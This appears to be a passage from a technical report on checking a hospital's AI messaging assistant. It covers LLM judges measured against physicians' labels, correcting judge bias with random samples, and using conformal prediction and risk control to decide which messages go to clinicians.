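The two columns use different measures, so a higher F1 doesn't mean that the judge is more reliable than the experts. The judge also did worse on whole responses than on single sources. Its scores for a response's overall sourcing had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Judges that two coding agents built without expert guidance did worse still, at 0.14 and 0.16. But those agents received no labelled examples and revised their work only once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from expert reasoning and how much from labels and extra tuning.

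Forum AI has an interest in the method's success. It keeps its test sets private so that AI companies cannot optimise for them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The white paper does not settle whether another equally qualified panel would produce different labels, and a hospital would need its own experts and standards.

For *ClinConsensus* (2026), Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to judge whether a response met a criterion. They trained it directly on 52,209 decisions by physicians and tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

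| Compared with physicians' decisions | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| A second group of physicians | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.826 |

The trained judge agreed with the physicians more closely than the two groups of physicians agreed with each other. This does not make it a better physician, since the noise ceiling can be higher than the agreement between experts. The test was also easier than it looks, because the judge had probably seen the test cases and their criteria during training. The physicians had labelled 23 models' answers to the same 250 cases, and Zheng and colleagues split the data by model rather than by case. The result is therefore good evidence that the judge can grade new answers to familiar cases, but weaker evidence that it can grade answers to new cases.

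GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Its ranking of the models was less affected, since four of its top five were also in the trained judge's top five. A hospital could use such a judge to compare two assistants, but would need to correct for its strictness before reporting how often replies meet the standard.

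### Correcting the judge with a small sample

The hospital can measure its judge's bias on the messages that clinicians reviewed at random. Suppose the judge reads all 60,000 replies from one month and marks 37% as complete. On the 600 randomly chosen replies, the clinicians mark 52% as complete and the judge 38%. The judge is therefore about 14 points too strict, and the corrected figure is 37% + 14% = 51%. In general,

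corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

The clinicians' verdicts remove the bias, and the judge's verdicts on the other replies reduce the effect of chance. If the judge and the clinicians disagree on 108 of the 600 replies, the margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 points if the hospital ignores the judge. Clinicians working alone would have to review about 930 replies to get the same 3.2-point margin.

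A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the hospital has another judge look for serious errors. It flags 10% of all replies and 66 of the 600 in the sample, including 18 of the 24 with errors that the clinicians found. With 48 false alarms and six misses, the corrected estimate has a margin of 2.3 points, which is worse than the clinicians' 1.6. The hospital can avoid this by giving the judge a weight w between 0 and 1:

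estimate = experts' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.26, so the estimate is 4% + 0.26 × (10% − 11%) = 3.7%, with a margin of 1.4 percentage points.

Correcting for the judge's bias requires a random sample, because triggered reviews would measure that bias only on suspicious messages. The correction applies to the average, not to individual verdicts. A judge may be too strict about chronic care and too lenient about carers, so the hospital should check these groups separately.

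The hospital has to measure the bias again whenever it changes the judge. In a safety test that Messing analysed, differences in overall strictness among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and the wording of the judges' instructions alone contributed less than 0.5%.

### Deciding how many cases to refer

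Reviews find errors after the patient has received the reply. Referral, which means handing a case to a person, can prevent them. The hospital could have the assistant give each of its replies a confidence score and refer the messages with the lowest scores. The results might look like this:

| Messages referred each day | Messages answered | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
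| 0 | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 50 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 32 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 17 | 1.1% |
| 600 | 1,400 | 10 | 0.7% |

The first 100 referrals prevent 30 errors, but increasing referrals from 400 to 600 prevents only seven more. The clinicians' time therefore limits how low the error rate can go.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any system has to refer to meet a target:

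(error rate without referral − target) / (1 − target)

To see why, suppose referral worked perfectly, so that every referred case would have been an error. To cut its error rate from 4% to 1%, the hospital would then have to refer 0.03 / 0.99, or about 3% of its messages. That is 61 a day, but the table shows it needs more than 400, because referring by confidence score also sends many good replies to the clinicians. In one of Kotte's examples, a language model that picks out names in news text has an error rate of 24%, so it must refer at least 15.6% of cases to reach a target of 10%.

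Better confidence scores bring the number of referrals closer to the minimum. Kotte tested six open language models on eight datasets. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error ranged from 3% to 80%. On most datasets, scores based on word probabilities were close to chance at separating good answers from bad ones. Measuring how often a model's answers agreed across ten tries at the same question worked better, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.82.

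A system can meet any error target by referring almost everything, so an operator may also need to promise to answer a minimum share of cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study when data can support both promises after the mix of cases changes in *Certify or Refuse*. Checking the error rate requires labelled cases from the old mix, while checking the share answered requires only unlabelled cases from the new one. In 1,024 simulated settings, their practical method could support both promises in only eight, compared with 583 for a version that knew exactly how the mix had changed. Neither supported a false promise. The practical method also could not support both promises when they moved from the SQuAD question set to NewsQA, which is about news articles. A hospital with such a result would have to accept more errors, refer more messages or collect better data.

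### Setting the threshold

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose a threshold from labelled cases. Suppose the assistant has to choose between urgent care, a call the same day and routine advice, and gives each action a probability. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 99 messages at random from those the assistant will handle, leaving out any used in training, and have clinicians choose the right action for each.
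2. Give each message a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the clinicians' action. A high score means that the assistant thought the right action unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate the rank of the threshold, (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90, rounding up if it is not a whole number. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
5. For a new message, keep every action whose score is at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.
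6. If exactly one action remains, let the assistant take it. Otherwise, refer the message.

If the assistant assigns 90% to urgent care, only that action remains. If it assigns 55% to urgent care, 35% to a call and 10% to routine advice, urgent care and the call remain, and a clinician decides.

The guarantee depends on an argument about ranks. If the new message comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the procedure keeps the right action. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) call the underlying assumption "exchangeability" in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. In practice, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases.

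The guarantee is also an average over cases. If carers sent a fifth of the messages, it would hold even if the remaining actions included the right one for 98% of patients' messages but only 58% of carers' messages. The hospital could use 99 messages from carers to set a separate threshold for them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier. The hospital's guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration messages. With only 99, the true rate for a particular threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

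A 90% guarantee applies to all messages together, so the assistant can be wrong on more than 10% of those it answers. Suppose it answers the 800 of 1,000 messages for which one action remains and refers the other 200, for which several remain, to people. All 100 permitted errors could fall among the 800, an error rate of 12.5%.

Conformal risk control, the method that Kotte tested, sets a limit on errors among the answered cases. It starts with a strict confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it adds a safety margin to the error rate among the n calibration cases that the system would answer:

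√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The procedure stops when the total exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 600 answered cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is five percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of 5% or less. A 1% target would require about 15,000 cases with no errors. Other formulas need less data when errors are rare. The best one in Kotte's tests met the target in 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, compared with 51 for this formula.

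### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

These guarantees can fail badly when their assumption does not hold. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set the threshold on questions about one subject and tested it on questions about another, across all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The threshold was meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. All 16 open language models fell well below that target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

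Giving more weight to calibration questions whose embeddings resembled those of the new questions raised the median for every model. It also made the sets of possible answers somewhat larger, which in a hospital would mean more referrals. The method doesn't need answers to the new questions, but it works only if the model behaves similarly on questions with similar embeddings. This assumption is risky in medicine, where embeddings can place "evidence of tumour" close to "no evidence of tumour".

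A threshold can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser changed only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, which controls how strongly its probabilities favour the top answer. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the answer sets from eight small models included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings as deployment. With thresholds from other settings, the average was 63.9%, and with the worst choice of settings it was 50.8%. A lower temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a right answer with a low probability can fall below a cutoff set at a higher temperature. The drop was much smaller on some other datasets. Using the highest threshold from any of the settings nearly always restored the target rate, but again made the answer sets larger.

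The hospital should therefore recalibrate whenever the model or its settings change. If it rents the model, the supplier may not tell it about a change, but a sudden jump or drop in referrals would be a warning.

Kotte also tested conformal risk control on a new dataset. With a 10% error target, its error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error did not reduce the number of failures, although it helped a lot when conditions changed gradually. In all 16 transfers, the model's error before referral was at least 40%, so meeting the target would have required referring at least a third of the cases. A monitor that also received the right answers to referred cases never exceeded the target, because it referred cases whenever it could not support keeping error within the target.

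Kotte proves that if conditions can change in any way, a method that gets feedback only on the cases it answers cannot guarantee its error rate unless it answers none. The hospital should therefore include referred messages in its random sample and have clinicians judge the replies the assistant would have sent.

These tests used public datasets with answer keys. They show that the guarantees can fail, but they don't predict how often a threshold based on clinicians' judgments would fail in a hospital.

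### Going back to the panel

New judgments from the panel help when the old ones do not settle the cases that now arrive. That may happen when a new kind of message becomes common, when a guideline changes or when reviewers start to disagree about what a good reply is. If the guidance is clear and the assistant fails to follow it, the hospital should fix the assistant instead. When a fact changes, such as where patients collect prescriptions, the panel needs to make new judgments only on the scenarios that the change affects.

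The panel should receive messages for which several actions remain after step 5, messages on which reviewers disagreed, and errors that no trigger caught. It should also receive some random messages, because the assistant can be confidently wrong, and a few of the original scenarios. If clinicians now choose differently on those scenarios, their standard may have changed, and mixing old and new judgments would give the reward model inconsistent training data.

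Goldfarb and colleagues send disagreements that reflect deeply different views to a larger group of experts, who decide by majority vote if they cannot agree. This gives the judge a clear label but hides the disagreement. The researchers plan to record ambiguity in future. The hospital should keep the individual votes from the start.

Cases chosen because the assistant was uncertain are useful for training but misleading as a measure of accuracy. Suppose the assistant was uncertain about 6,000 of the month's 60,000 messages. The panel judges 300 of these and finds 66 errors, then judges 100 of the other 54,000 and finds two. Counting all 400 equally gives an error rate of 17%. To correct this, the hospital divides each case by its chance of selection. Each uncertain message stands for 20 messages and each of the others for 540, so the estimated number of errors is

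66 × 20 + 2 × 540 = 2,400

That is 4% of 60,000. The hospital can do this calculation only if it recorded how it chose the cases. The result also depends heavily on two errors, which contribute almost as much to the total as the other 66.

Unweighted results can also exaggerate improvement. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate on uncertain messages, which make up a tenth of the total, from 22% to 15%. That removes about a third of the errors on those messages, but if nothing else changes, the overall error rate falls only from 4% to 3.3%. The hospital should keep its random reviews out of the training data and use them to check whether the new version is better.
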